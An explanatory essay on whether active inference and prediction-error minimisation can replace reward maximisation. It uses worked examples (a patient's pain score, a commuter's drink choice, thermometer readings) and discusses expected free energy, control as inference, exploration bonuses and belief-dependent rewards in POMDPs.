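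The concession makes the theory less useful for working out what people value. If good means "easy to predict", we can infer what a person values from what they are able to predict, but if it means "close to a set point", we have to find out what the set points are, and they could be anything. Demski pointed out that evolution selected the set points for sugar and sex because they helped animals reproduce. They were never accurate predictions, since most animals get much less of either than would satisfy them. One could just as well say that people minimise "some kind of error". This is no more complicated than Worley's version, which also has to specify how the predictions differ from honest ones.

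Demski's main objection was that predicting something and wanting it lead to different plans. Someone who treats a good outcome as a fact has no reason to bring it about. If the patient predicts that tomorrow's pain will be 2, she takes this as given, so she leaves the tablets in the drawer and invites a friend for straight after the nurse's visit. If she instead wants the pain to be 2, she thinks about how it could be worse, so she sets an alarm for the tablet, checks that the packet will last the weekend and asks the nurse to go slowly.

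This is also why people ask each other whether a statement is a forecast or a hope. If the patient says "it won't hurt tomorrow", her husband needs to know which she means, because only the hope is a reason to go to the pharmacy. Worley had no satisfying explanation of why people separate beliefs from goals if both come from a single mechanism, but suggested that we notice goals through the actions they produce, while beliefs stay internal. Demski answered that beliefs are just as close to action as goals are. A person who jumps at a loud noise is reacting to a belief, and plenty of people have goals they never act on.

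Demski also doubted that fixing a prediction is enough to produce action. In a network where each part learns to lower its own current error, fixing one part's prediction leaves the network's model of the world with a false belief it cannot revise. The other parts would not plan to make that belief true unless some part worked as a reinforcement learner, with the fixed part's error as its penalty.

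One reply was that predictions often cover more than the next moment. When you hear people start singing "Happy Birthday", you already predict the next half-minute. A system that has memorised such sequences might steer events towards completing the one it has begun, even if it never tries to make the future easier to predict in general. A patient who predicts "I get up, I take the tablet, it hardly hurts" could then act out the whole sequence. But she would need a reason to begin that sequence, because the one she has lived through every morning ends in pain.

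### Christiano's two algorithms

Paul Christiano, who helped to develop the training of AI systems from human feedback, separated two procedures in another discussion on the forum. People might describe either as "minimising prediction error". Algorithm A works like this:

1. Turn your preferences into optimistic beliefs. The patient assumes that tomorrow's pain will be mild.
2. Adjust your other beliefs to fit, including beliefs about what you will do. Suppose the pain is mild nine times in ten with a tablet and one time in ten without, and that she began with no idea whether she would take one. Given that the pain will be mild, Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.9 that she takes it.
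3. Do what you now believe you will do.

In the first step, the patient uses her optimism to choose an action. Christiano says that algorithm A is equivalent to forming beliefs in the normal way and then acting to get what you want, so the use of prediction is "just an implementation detail". Using optimism this way also avoids Demski's objection, as long as she keeps it out of her forecasts. If she uses it to forecast how much a missed tablet would hurt, she will again leave the packet in the drawer.

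Algorithm B works the other way round:

1. For each plan, forecast what you would observe.
2. Work out how large your prediction errors would be, and add them up over time.
3. Choose the plan with the lowest total.

Suppose that without a tablet the patient's pain is equally likely to be 6.5 or 7.5, and that with one it is equally likely to be 0 or 4. Her expected squared error is the variance of the pain plus the squared distance between its average and μ. It comes out very differently for an honest forecast, which follows the average of whichever plan she picks, and for a set point that stays at 2:

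| Plan | Average pain | Expected squared error, honest forecast | Expected squared error, set point of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tablet | 7 | 0.25 | 25.25 |
| Tablet | 2 | 4 | 4 |

Algorithm B leaves her in pain when it uses an honest forecast, because her pain is more predictable without the tablet. It has her take the tablet when it uses the set point instead.

Algorithm B optimises reward, with prediction error as the penalty. Its planner chooses actions that maximise the sum of −e over the future, as the third premise of the argument for negative reward requires. Algorithm A also has a reward, but that reward is whatever preference went into the first step. Its errors are steps in a calculation, and their future size is not part of the agent's objective.

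Christiano thought that B was much more complicated to build than A, and doubted that people work that way. B could make you read a textbook, so that less would surprise you later, or lock yourself in a dark room. He also warned against counting evidence for A as evidence for B. Finding that the brain plans with the same machinery it uses for perception would support A, but would not show that people try to keep their future prediction errors low.

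Christiano took Friston to mean B, but the literature on active inference contains both A and B. *A formal model of interpersonal inference* starts from an agent who "believes that her actions will lead to *good* outcomes", which is the first step of A. Models that use expected free energy compare plans by their forecast outcomes, as B does, but they measure those outcomes against a prior preference and add a term for uncertainty. In the patient's case, the preference has the same function as the set point in the last column of the table.

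### What a failed action reveals

In *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle*, Byrnes argues that changing your predictions and changing the world can't be the same algorithm. If the patient predicts 7 and feels 4, she learns that she should have predicted 4. If she takes a tablet and still feels 4 when she wanted 2, she doesn't learn what she should have done. Taking the tablet earlier or using ice might have worked better, or nothing might have helped. Correcting a prediction is a supervised learning problem, because each attempt comes with the right answer. Byrnes concludes that choosing an action needs reinforcement learning, because the result doesn't show which action would have been best.

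Byrnes notes a complication in many reinforcement learning systems, which have an actor that chooses actions and a critic that estimates how well things are going. The critic gets feedback on how far off its estimates were, so it can learn by supervision, but the actor can't. He thinks that in the human brain even the critic is separate from the model of the world, with the critic centred on the striatum, deep in the brain, and the model on the cortex.

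Planning with a model weakens the argument. Suppose the patient believes that every ten minutes between the tablet and the nurse's visit takes one point off the pain. She wants to get from 7 to 2, so she waits 50 minutes, but the pain only falls to 4. Three points in 50 minutes is 0.6 per ten minutes, so she corrects her model and calculates that she should have waited about 83 minutes. She has found a better action by learning only from an ordinary prediction error, without ever having tried waiting that long.

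So "needs reinforcement learning" is too strong if reinforcement learning means trying actions and seeing which ones are rewarded. It is true in the wider sense of the term, which includes methods that learn a model and plan with it. The patient's learning still differs from her planning. When she learns, the 50 minutes are fixed and she changes the 0.6, and when she plans, she does the reverse. Only planning uses the 2 that she is aiming for. Byrnes is right to distinguish learning from planning, even though both use the same model.

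Having a model also doesn't remove all of the difficulty he describes. The patient can't tell from one bad morning whether the tablet is slow or just weak, and these call for different remedies. If she has never tried ice, her model gives her no estimate for it, so at some point she has to experiment. She also still has to find the best plan, and with three options each morning, there are 59,049 possible plans for the next ten days.

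Some actions need neither trial nor planning, because the error itself determines the correction. If the patient's hand is ten centimetres short of the glass, it has to move ten centimetres further. A reflex can make that correction because, as in a thermostat, the link from error to action is already in place. A pain score of 7, however, doesn't determine whether the patient should take a tablet or use ice. Active inference researchers study both kinds of task, which *Dynamic planning in hierarchical active inference* (Priorelli and Stoianov, 2024) calls continuous motor control and discrete decision-making. Byrnes's argument is weak for reaching but much stronger for choosing a treatment.

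### Expecting without wanting

The patient expects a 7 but wants a 2. Byrnes considers it obvious that people can expect something without wanting it, or want it without expecting it, and thinks this contradicts the foundations of active inference. He says he has not seen anyone in the field address the problem in a way that makes sense to him. Philosophers and psychologists have argued about it for years, and some of the replies are better than he suggests.

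Klein (2018), in *What do predictive coders want?*, argued that attempts to explain motivation by prediction alone either conflict with the evidence or require impossible amounts of computation. Junker and colleagues summarise a later argument of his about how people learn what to want. Suppose the prediction "when the nurse is due, I take a tablet" drives what a patient does. It has to survive a week in which the pharmacy has run out, or she would come to expect mornings without tablets. But if her doctor tells her that the tablets are harming her kidneys, it has to change at once.

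She could have had the exception built in from the start, but she would also need exceptions for a new allergy, a faulty batch and countless other things. If she has desires as well as beliefs, this isn't a problem, because she can stop wanting to take the tablets while still believing that they relieve pain. Klein's own example is a thirsty person who learns that the water is contaminated.

Yon, Heyes and Press (2020), in *Beliefs and desires in the predictive brain*, find the same conflict within a single moment. When you reach for a mug, one state can't represent both where your hand is and where you want it to be. Adjusting precision doesn't help, because giving more weight to the prediction means giving less to the evidence. To take an extreme case, the patient whose "prediction" of 2 was 99 times as precise as her senses would judge a pain of 7 to be 2.05, and have no reason to ask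 the nurse to stop.

Active inference accounts of movement assume that the brain turns down the signals from a moving limb until the limb reaches the predicted position. Yon and colleagues object that people can watch and correct their movements as they make them, for example when something unexpectedly disturbs a reach. They allow that some levels of the brain may not separate beliefs from desires, but hold that at least one level does.

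Their clinical examples are less decisive. People with an addiction can expect a drug to give them no pleasure and still feel driven to take it, and people with obsessive-compulsive disorder feel strong urges to do things they believe have no effect. These cases show that people can feel an urge to act without expecting a good result. But a defender of prediction can reply that the person predicts taking the drug and, separately, predicts not enjoying it. That reply works less well for the patient, because what she expects and what she wants are two values of the same quantity.

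Clark, in *Beyond desire?*, defends the view that prediction is enough, and treats desires as webs of prior beliefs that shape what the brain predicts. Junker and colleagues explain how this could produce action. The brain predicts what it would observe if it had acted, and when that prediction is precise enough, the body makes it come true. The patient can predict that her pain would average 2 if she took a tablet and about 7 if she didn't, but the second prediction is more reliable. If precision measures reliability, she should act on the second prediction and wrongly skip the tablet. If it measures how much she wants the outcome, the explanation still relies on desire.

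Krupnik (2025), in *Born to act*, also thinks the division between belief and desire is unnecessary, and defines desire as a chain of inferences that starts from how the agent's feelings are changing and ends with the precision of particular courses of action. Precision therefore depends on something other than how reliable a prediction has been, so the patient's 2 and her 7 still get their influence from different sources.

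*The Revised Reward Theory of Desire* treats desires as states of a system that predicts how much reward is about to arrive. The philosophers Nomy Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder had rejected this idea because predictions are true or false and desires are neither. If the patient expects a pain of 7 and feels a 3, she was wrong, but if she wants a 2 and feels a 7, she is disappointed without having been wrong. The paper replies that the objection rests on a misconception of what desires must be like. Even if it does, the theory needs another way to distinguish being mistaken from being disappointed, because the patient will respond differently to each.

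Smith, Ramstead and Kiefer (2022), in *Active inference models do not contradict folk psychology*, distinguish two kinds of active inference model. Models of motor control need not contain desires, but models of decision-making do, because some of their terms encode what the agent wants and how strongly. These terms are called beliefs in the mathematics only because they are probability distributions. If the patient's prior preference gives mild pain a probability of 0.9 and severe pain 0.1, she wants mild pain. If the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.4, she would want it less. Smith and colleagues also simulated agents that left a dark room for different reasons. Their models separate the drive for information from the drive for reward, both of which people would ordinarily describe as "wanting to go out".

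Junker and colleagues reach much the same conclusion by looking at what the models store. One table holds the probability of each observation in each state, and another holds how actions change the state. The agent updates both from experience. A third table holds the preferred outcomes. They imagine an agent that prefers to see red but lives where everything is blue. It learns to expect blue but still prefers red. The patient could be built the same way, with a 7 in the tables she learns from and a 2 in the table she plans with.

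This answers Byrnes's objection for the decision models, but some proponents have to give up their promise to explain behaviour without goals or desires. Their models now have a separate component that guides action and isn't revised to fit the evidence. *Active Inference. The Free Energy Principle in Mind, Brain, and Behavior*, a review of the textbook of that name, questions the textbook's claim that an organism has an "implicit *optimism bias*" about reaching its preferred states. Beliefs about what is likely seem too advanced for a bacterium. If the preference is only a set point, the bacterium needs no such beliefs, but then the error it keeps low is its distance from a goal, as Schwarz argued.

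The separation also depends on how preferences change. Junker and colleagues discuss 2021 simulations in which Noor Sajid and colleagues let agents learn preferences from experience, using the same Bayesian updating by which the agents learned about the world. The agents came to prefer whatever they observed most often. When they ran into obstacles more often than they reached the goal, they learned to seek out the obstacles. A patient who learned this way would start by wanting a 2, but after enough mornings at 7 she would not take her tablets, because she had come to prefer 7.

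## Converting rewards into predictions and back

A prior preference describes what an agent wants as a probability distribution, and a reward function describes it as a number for each outcome. One formula converts either into the other. Suppose a commuter buys a drink every morning, and coffee is worth 2 to him and tea is worth 1. Raise e to the power of each reward, and divide by the total, Z, so that the results add up to 1:

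p(o) = exp(r(o)) / Z

Since e² is 7.39 and e¹ is 2.72, Z is 10.11, and p gives coffee a probability of 0.731 and tea 0.269. Taking minus the logarithm of both sides gives the surprise of each drink under p:

−ln p(o) = −r(o) + ln Z

The surprise of coffee is 0.313 and tea's is 1.313. Tea is worse by exactly 1, the same gap as in reward, because ln Z is the same for both. So while p stays fixed, the policy with the lowest expected surprise also has the highest expected reward. This holds over many mornings too, as long as the number of mornings doesn't depend on what he does.

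This surprise depends on the probability that p assigns to the drink, which may differ from the commuter's own forecast. If the kiosk has run out of coffee, he can be certain of getting tea even though p still gives tea a probability of only 0.269.

The reverse conversion uses the logarithm of a preferred distribution as the reward. A lizard whose preferred distribution is a Gaussian centred on 35 °C then gets a penalty proportional to its squared distance from 35 °C, plus a constant. Some rewards can't be converted into a distribution. If every coin is worth 1 and there is no limit to how many coins one can have, Z is infinite and p doesn't exist. An outcome with a preferred probability of zero gets a reward of minus infinity, so no benefit could justify any risk of it.

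### Choosing the best drink or matching the preference

An agent can use p in two ways. It can seek outcomes that are probable under p, or it can try to make the distribution of its actual outcomes, q, equal to p. Millidge (2021), in *Applications of the Free Energy Principle to Machine Learning and Neuroscience*, distinguishes these as "evidence" and "divergence" objectives. The divergence between the two distributions is

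D[q ‖ p] = expected surprise under p − H[q]

where H[q], the entropy, measures how varied the outcomes are. It is zero if the commuter always has the same drink.

| Habit | Expected reward | Expected surprise | Entropy | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always coffee | 2 | 0.313 | 0 | 0.313 |
| Coffee on 73.1% of mornings, otherwise tea | 1.731 | 0.582 | 0.582 | 0 |
| Always tea | 1 | 1.313 | 0 | 1.313 |

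Always having coffee minimises expected surprise, but mixing the drinks in proportion to p minimises the divergence. The results differ because minimising the divergence is the same as maximising expected reward plus entropy, as substituting the reward for the surprise shows. Sajid and colleagues write that a reward maximiser tries to spend all its time in the most rewarding state, while an agent that matches a distribution visits states in proportion to their preferred probabilities.

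The entropy bonus is the same whatever causes the variety in outcomes. Suppose one machine always dispenses coffee and a faulty one dispenses tea 26.9% of the time. A commuter who minimises divergence uses the faulty machine, even though the first would give more reward.

Fixed rewards for each drink can't make the mixture the only best choice, because every extra morning of coffee adds the same amount. The best habit is then all coffee or all tea, unless the two rewards are equal. Milosevic, Hinrichs and Scherf (2026), in *Active Inference as a Convex Markov Decision Process*, show that the objective can still be broken into step-by-step rewards, but these depend on the agent's current policy. Apart from a constant, the commuter's reward becomes r(o) − ln q(o), so a drink earns more reward the less often he has it. If he has coffee on 90% of mornings, the reward is 2.11 for coffee and 3.30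 for tea, so he should drink more tea. At 73.1% coffee, both rewards are 2.31 and he has no reason to change.

The two aims come together as p becomes sharper. Multiply each reward by a number β before taking the exponential:

| β | Coffee's share under p | Expected reward from matching p | Divergence if he always has coffee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.1% | 1.731 | 0.313 |
| 3 | 95.3% | 1.953 | 0.049 |
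| 5 | 99.3% | 1.993 | 0.007 |

Matching p now maximises expected reward plus 1/β times the entropy, so the bonus for variety shrinks as β grows. The scale of the rewards also matters. Valuing coffee at 10 and tea at 5 leaves a reward maximiser's choices unchanged, but a commuter who matches p will almost never choose tea.

### The mountain car

If preferred probabilities can replace rewards, a theory of behaviour may be able to leave rewards out. Friston, Daunizeau and Kiebel made an early case for this in *Reinforcement Learning or Active Inference?* (2009), using a standard test problem. A car in a valley has to reach a point on one slope, but its engine is too weak to climb straight there, so it must first back up the opposite slope to gain speed. The researchers first exposed the agent to an altered environment whose forces carried the car to the target, and the agent learned to expect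 that motion. They then put it in the ordinary valley, where it acted to fulfil those expectations and reached the target without any reward.

The demonstration shows that an agent can reach a goal without receiving a reward signal while it acts. The researchers still supplied the goal by choosing the target and building an environment in which the agent learned to expect it. By the conversion above, the logarithm of the agent's learned probabilities is a reward function.

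Tschantz, Millidge and colleagues (2020) also used a mountain car in *Reinforcement Learning through Active Inference*, but kept the reward, which the car got only at the goal. They treated reward as one of the agent's observations and gave the agent a preferred distribution over how much reward it would observe. Their agent, which also sought information about how the car moves, explored nearly all the possible positions and speeds and reached the goal in its first trial. A version that pursued only the preferred rewards stayed in the region that random actions could reach. Both versions had the same preferences about reward, so the advantage came from exploring.

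In *Perception, Action and Utility* (2012), Gershman and Daw object to merging probability with utility. Decision theory keeps them apart because they can vary independently, as they do for the patient who expects a 7 but wants a 2. If the commuter's kiosk has coffee on one morning in ten and tea on the rest, and a single distribution describes both what usually happens and what he prefers, then coffee's reward is ln 0.1 = −2.30 and tea's is ln 0.9 = −0.11. He would come to prefer tea just because the kiosk has it more often.

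The objection is decisive against a model that uses one distribution both to predict observations and to encode preferences. In *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, Champion, Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that some earlier literature equated an agent's preferences with the probabilities its model gives to observations. They instead use one distribution to forecast what will happen under a plan and another, the target, to encode what the agent wants. This restores the distinction that Gershman and Daw wanted to keep.

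### Expected free energy

With a forecast and a target, an agent can score a plan before carrying it out. Expected free energy, G, is a score of this kind, and lower is better. One common version is

G = D[Q(o) ‖ p(o)] + the average of H[P(o | s)]

The first term, called risk, is the divergence between the observations the agent forecasts under the plan and the ones it prefers. The second, ambiguity, is how uncertain the observations would be even if the agent knew the hidden state. The same score can also take the form

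G = expected surprise under p − expected information gain

Information gain is the divergence between the agent's belief about the hidden state after an observation and its belief before.

Suppose the commuter has two identical flasks at work, one of coffee and one of tea, and no idea which is which. He can sniff one of them before he drinks. He doesn't care what he smells, so his preferred distribution gives each smell a probability of one half. The score of a sniff then depends on how good his nose is:

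| His nose is right | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected surprise | Information gain | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half the time | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Four times in five | 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.193 | 0.500 |
| Always | 0 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |

In every row, risk plus ambiguity equals expected surprise minus information gain. A better nose lowers the score, even though no smell is better than another. Some versions also reward information about the model itself, such as how reliable his nose is. *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (Nuijten, van de Laar and de Vries, 2026) calls this term novelty.

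Other versions measure risk over hidden states instead of observations. Champion and colleagues compare four formulations and find that the two given above are equal to each other. The other two, risk over states plus ambiguity and a formulation in terms of energy and entropy, are also equal to each other, and their value is never lower than that of the first pair. All four agree if each state produces its own unique observation. Otherwise, the plan that scores best on one pair may not score best on the other.

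Preferences over states and over observations can also contradict each other. In an example from Champion and colleagues, each of two states produces its matching observation 60% of the time, and the agent wants one of the observations 80% of the time. The preferred probabilities of the two states would then have to be 2 and −1, which is impossible. In the flask example, if the commuter's nose is right 60% of the time, even a flask that certainly holds coffee will smell of coffee to him only 60% of the time, so he can't smell coffee 80% of the time.

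*Active Inference in Discrete State Spaces from First Principles* (2025) points out that the usual formula for expected free energy (G) does not give the average variational free energy an agent will have in the future, and that writers generally adopt it because its terms have an appealing interpretation. So minimising free energy now, by perceiving accurately, doesn't by itself commit an agent to minimising G when it plans.

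Nuijten and colleagues try to close this gap. They add factors called epistemic priors to the generative model. These favour plans that leave many future states possible, states that give clear observations, and observations that are informative about the agent's model. Minimising ordinary free energy on the enlarged model then means minimising the expected G plus a penalty for changing beliefs. This lets one inference procedure handle both perception and planning. It does less to justify G, because the researchers constructed the priors to produce that result. The priors also depend on the beliefs that the agent is still computing, so the agent has to find beliefs and priors that are consistent with each other.

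### Control as inference and KL control

Reinforcement learning also has methods that treat planning as inference. Control as inference defines the probability of success as proportional to exp(r), where r is the reward. The agent assumes that it succeeded and uses Bayes' rule to infer which actions it probably took. Christiano's algorithm A, which starts from optimistic beliefs, has the same structure.

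The agent may wrongly infer good luck as well as good actions. Suppose the commuter can have tea for certain, worth 1, or use a machine that gives him coffee half the time, worth 2, and otherwise takes his money and gives him nothing, worth −2. The machine has an expected reward of 0, so he should have tea. But the average of exp(r) is 3.76 for the machine and 2.72 for the tea. If he starts out equally likely to choose either, inference from success gives a probability of 0.58 to choosing the machine. Most successes at the machine come from mornings when it happened to work, which he can't control.

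A correction holds the agent's beliefs about chance fixed and lets only its actions change. The weights then become exp(0) = 1 and exp(1) = 2.72, and the machine's probability falls to 0.27. In its usual corrected form, control as inference maximises expected reward plus the entropy of the agent's actions. This differs from matching a distribution of outcomes, because actions can vary when outcomes don't. If two buttons both dispense coffee, pressing each half the time earns the entropy bonus but doesn't make the drinks more varied.

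In KL control, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the agent maximises reward minus a penalty, which is the divergence between what happens under its control and what would have happened by default. If the default is the commuter's habit, a slightly better drink may not be worth a change of routine. When the method treats chance events as something the agent can alter by accepting a penalty, it has the same problem with luck.

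None of these methods rewards information for its own sake. Nuijten and colleagues tested how this affects performance in a T-shaped maze, where one arm holds a reward and a cue elsewhere shows which arm. Over 200 episodes, an agent with an objective like that of KL control reached the reward 48% of the time, and an agent with a version corrected for luck reached it 52% of the time. Neither ever visited the cue. With the epistemic priors added, the agent visited the cue and reached the reward in every episode.

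In a harder task, an agent had to find a key and unlock a door while seeing only the squares around it. The corrected version and the version with epistemic priors both succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 4% without the correction. The key and door came into view as the agent moved around, so it didn't need a separate reason to look for information. In the T-maze, visiting the cue also raises expected reward, because the chance of getting the reward goes from 50% to 100%, so a reward maximiser would go there too if it could foresee that the cue would change its next choice.

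### When active inference maximises reward

Foreseeing one's own later choices is also central to the results proved in *Reward Maximisation through Discrete Active Inference* (Da Costa, Sajid and colleagues, 2023). The proofs assume that the agent knows the reward function and how its actions change the world, and can compute its beliefs exactly. Its preferences are proportional to exp(βr), and β grows without limit. Under these conditions, the standard form of active inference is guaranteed to choose reward-maximising actions only when it plans one step ahead. A recursive form called sophisticated inference, in which the agent anticipates its own later choices, is guaranteed to do so over any finite number of steps.

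The standard form scores fixed sequences of actions. Suppose the commuter can go to one of two cafés. The first has a left tap and a right tap. Each day one of them, chosen at random, gives coffee worth 2, and the other gives nothing. A sign inside shows which tap has the coffee. The second café always serves a drink worth 1.5. Going to the first café and using the left tap has an expected reward of 1, and so does going there and using the right tap. A planner that compares fixed sequences therefore picks the second café, although going to the first and following the sign would give 2 every time.

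An agent using the recursive form starts from the last decision. It works out the best tap for each thing the sign could show, calculates that the first café is worth 2, and goes there. This is backward induction, the standard way to solve such problems in reinforcement learning and control theory. If several plans are equally rewarding, the agent chooses those that leave a wider range of futures possible. Da Costa and colleagues caution that sophisticated inference in practice generally uses approximate beliefs, so its performance depends on how good the approximation is.

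The difference affected results when Nuijten and colleagues tested planning methods in a maze where actions can fail at random. Standard planning with expected free energy visited an informative cue in 66% of episodes and earned an average reward of 0.56. Sophisticated inference always visited the cue and earned 0.96. Their own method, which also chooses actions according to the state it reaches, earned 1.00.

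Wei (2024), in *Value of Information and Reward Specification in Active Inference and POMDPs*, explains that the bonus for information gain partly makes up for a flaw in how a standard active inference agent plans. The agent plans as if later observations won't change its beliefs, so its plans leave out the benefit of using those observations to make better choices. An ideal reward maximiser needs no separate bonus because it already values an observation for the better choice it may make afterwards. Wei derives an upper limit on how much reward an agent can lose compared with the ideal one, both with and without the bonus, and the limit is lower with it.

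The proof relies on strong assumptions, including that every step provides at least 2 nats of information, enough to pick out one of about seven equally likely possibilities. But sniffing a flask provides at most 0.693 nats. The result compares worst cases, so it doesn't show that the bonus helps on every task.

The flasks show why information gain is only a rough substitute. If the commuter drinks from a flask at random, his expected reward is 1.5. A perfect sniff raises it to 2, so the sniff is worth 0.5. A sniff that is right four times in five raises it to 1.8, so it is worth 0.3. Dividing by the information gains of 0.693 and 0.193 gives 0.72 units of reward per unit of information for the perfect sniff and 1.56 for the less reliable one. If he liked both drinks equally, sniffing would give him the same information but no extra reward, so no single exchange rate between information and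 reward is right in all these cases.

Active inference also has an exchange rate between reward and information gain, even though both belong to one formula. Sajid and colleagues say that the theory needs no separate parameter to balance them, but grant that the precision of the agent's priors plays a similar role. In Wei's formulation, if preferences are proportional to exp(λr), the agent maximises reward plus 1/λ times the information gain. When λ is small, seeking information can distract the agent from the task. The recursive form is especially prone to this because it already counts an observation's value for later choices before adding the information bonus. As λ grows, the bonus approaches zero, leaving ordinary reward maximisation.

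*Active inference and artificial reasoning* (2025) instead describes this sum as expected information gain with costs or constraints added. On that view, an agent that gives up reward to learn more isn't making a mistake, because reward isn't its only aim.

### Learning how the world works

The agents discussed so far know how their actions affect the world. Kandemir and Çelikok (2026), in *What Information Buys in Active Inference*, studied agents that have to learn this over many episodes. They measured regret, the total reward an agent loses compared with one that knows the world from the start.

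After an agent has tried an action N times, the typical error in its estimate of the action's value is proportional to 1/√N. The information gained from one more try is proportional to 1/N, so it shrinks faster. Between 100 and 10,000 tries, the error falls by a factor of 10 and the information gain by a factor of 100. A bonus based on information gain can therefore fade while the estimate is still wrong. If the best action does badly in its first few tries by chance, the agent may abandon it for good and keep losing reward in every episode. Kandemir and Çelikok prove that this happens in some environments, both for active inference and for control as inference without an added exploration term.

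Using a suitably scaled square root of the information gain fixes the problem. If the agent's simplified picture of the world is exact, its regret grows only with the square root of the number of steps, so the average loss per step tends to zero. For a fixed reward, this guarantee is no better than that of the leading reinforcement learning method used for comparison. Information gain does better when someone, possibly the agent itself, chooses new goals in response to the agent's data, because information about how the world works stays useful when the reward changes, while a bonus designed around the old reward can mislead the agent.

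*Curiosity is Knowledge* (2026) gives a more favourable result, but assumes that curiosity has enough weight. At each step, some option's weighted information gain must be at least as large as its expected loss. The loss at that step is then no larger than the weighted information gained. An agent that starts with limited uncertainty can gain only limited information, so its total loss is also limited, provided the weight stays bounded. The linear losses that Kandemir and Çelikok found arise when the weight doesn't grow with the number of episodes, so a designer can't choose the weight once and rely on it everywhere.

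Milosevic and colleagues point out that when the model is fixed, a step-by-step algorithm can find the policy with the lowest expected free energy. But an agent that learns while it acts collects data under its current policy, fits its model to those data, and uses the model to choose its next policy. This gives active inference the structure of performative reinforcement learning, in which the rewards and the environment's behaviour can change with the agent's policy. The guarantees for a fixed model are therefore not enough to determine where the whole process will end up.

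*Distributional Active Inference* (2026) surveys a growing number of studies in which active inference agents often do about as well as classical reinforcement learning on standard tests. A prominent recent example is AXIOM (Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues, 2025), which learns simple arcade-style games within 10,000 steps each by dividing the screen into objects and modelling how they move and interact. It chooses actions by adding the reward it predicts to the information it expects to gain about its model. AXIOM generally matched or beat two strong deep reinforcement learning systems after the same amount of play. Its built-in assumptions about objects may explain much of that speed, so we can't tell from the scores how much expected free energy contributed. The games supply the rewards, and AXIOM learns to predict them along with everything else on the screen.

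## Rewards defined on the world and rewards the agent constructs

An arcade game awards the same points for the same event, whatever the player expected. A prediction error depends on the prediction as well as the event, so two players watching one screen can have different errors. To see how much this matters, it helps to separate four things that a reward can depend on:

| What the reward depends on | Formula | Example |
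|---|---|---|
| The state of the world, s | r(s) | 1 if there is food in the room, 0 if there isn't |
| The observation, o | r(o) | −(o − 20)², where o is a thermometer reading in °C |
| The belief, b | ρ(b) | How sure the agent is about which cupboard holds the food |
| The observation and the agent's current model, m | r(o, m) | −(o − μ)², where μ is the reading that the model currently predicts |

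The reward for food is state-based. The rewards in the bottom two rows are self-constructed, because they can change while the world stays the same. Prediction error from a learned model belongs in the last row.

A reward for thermometer readings is close to a state-based reward, and *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) notes that converting the first into the second is trivial. You average the reward over the readings each state could produce. If the thermometer is right on average and its errors have a standard deviation of 1 °C, a room at temperature s gives an expected reward of −(s − 20)² − 1, whatever the agent predicts. The state then has to include everything that affects the reading, such as a candle under the thermometer.

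### Two agents in one room

Suppose a room is at 20 °C and contains some food. A local agent has always lived there and predicts 20. A newcomer from a warmer building predicts 25. If each gets minus its squared error as a reward, the local gets 0 and the newcomer gets −25. Now let the newcomer learn, by moving its prediction halfway towards each reading:

| Reading | Room | Newcomer's prediction | Newcomer's reward | Local's reward | Reward for food, either agent |
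|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20 | 25 | −25 | 0 | 1 |
| Second | 20 | 22.5 | −6.25 | 0 | 1 |
| Third | 20 | 21.25 | −1.56 | 0 | 1 |
| Fourth | 20 | 20.63 | −0.39 | 0 | 1 |

The newcomer's reward rises towards 0 even though the room hasn't changed. A reward for food would have been the same for both agents throughout.

Which changes would improve the room also depends on the agent. If someone had heated the room to 25 °C before the first reading, the newcomer would have received a reward of 0 and the local a reward of −25.

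The newcomer's estimates of each place's value go out of date as its predictions change. Suppose the room is at 20 °C, a corridor is at 24 °C, and the newcomer predicts the same temperature in both. On arrival it predicts 25 °C, so it would get −1 in the corridor and −25 in the room, and it should leave the room. Once it predicts 20 °C, it would get −16 in the corridor and 0 in the room, so it should stay. If it still relied on its early estimates, it would leave the room even though its reward is now higher there.

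An observer who can see the whole room can work out the reward for food, but would also need to know what each agent predicts to work out its prediction-error reward. Seeing the newcomer walk into the corridor is weak evidence of what it predicts, since it might have gone there for the light.

Finally, the reward doesn't favour any particular temperature. An agent that predicts correctly gets 0 at 5 °C, at 20 °C and at 40 °C, and a learner will come to predict any temperature that stays constant. A designer who wants the room at 20 °C has to fix μ at 20. That makes μ a set point and the reward −(o − 20)², as in the table's second row, which converts into a state-based reward.

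For the same reason, a fixed prior preference mostly keeps an active inference agent's reward from drifting as the agent learns. The term in its score for preferred outcomes, ln p(o), depends only on the observation, but the term for information gain is self-constructed because it depends on the agent's belief.

### Rewards for knowing something

The standard model of an agent that can't see the whole state is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. Its reward depends on the state and the action. Since the agent doesn't know the state, it plans with the average reward under its belief:

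ρ(b, a) = Σₛ b(s) r(s, a)

Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards*, argue that this leaves out some tasks. Suppose the food is in one of two cupboards and the agent's task is to know which. A natural reward is the number of bits by which its belief beats a blind guess:

ρ(b) = log₂ |S| + Σₛ b(s) log₂ b(s)

where |S| is the number of possible states. The agent gets 1 if it is certain of the left cupboard, 1 if it is certain of the right, and 0 if it thinks them equally likely. No state-based reward can reproduce these numbers. To pay 1 for both kinds of certainty, it would have to pay 1 when the food is on the left and 1 when it is on the right, and the average for an undecided agent would then also be 1.

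In an example from Araya-López and colleagues, an agent has to locate a hidden object. It can succeed without ever seeing the object, by looking everywhere else. When it checks the last empty place, only its knowledge changes. The state could include the agent's whole history, but they warn that this leads to a "combinatorial explosion". With four actions and two possible observations, each step multiplies the number of histories by eight, so there are over a billion after ten steps. A belief about ten hiding places takes only ten numbers, one probability for each place.

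Rewarding beliefs directly adds fairly little difficulty to planning. Araya-López and colleagues prove that if the reward is a convex function of the belief, the value function is convex too. With a convex reward, the reward for a mixture of two beliefs is never more than the same mixture of their rewards. This suits any measure of knowledge, since mixing two confident beliefs gives a less confident one. Planners for ordinary POMDPs already represent value as the upper surface of many flat planes, and they can approximate a convex reward in the same way, with an error that stays within a known limit.

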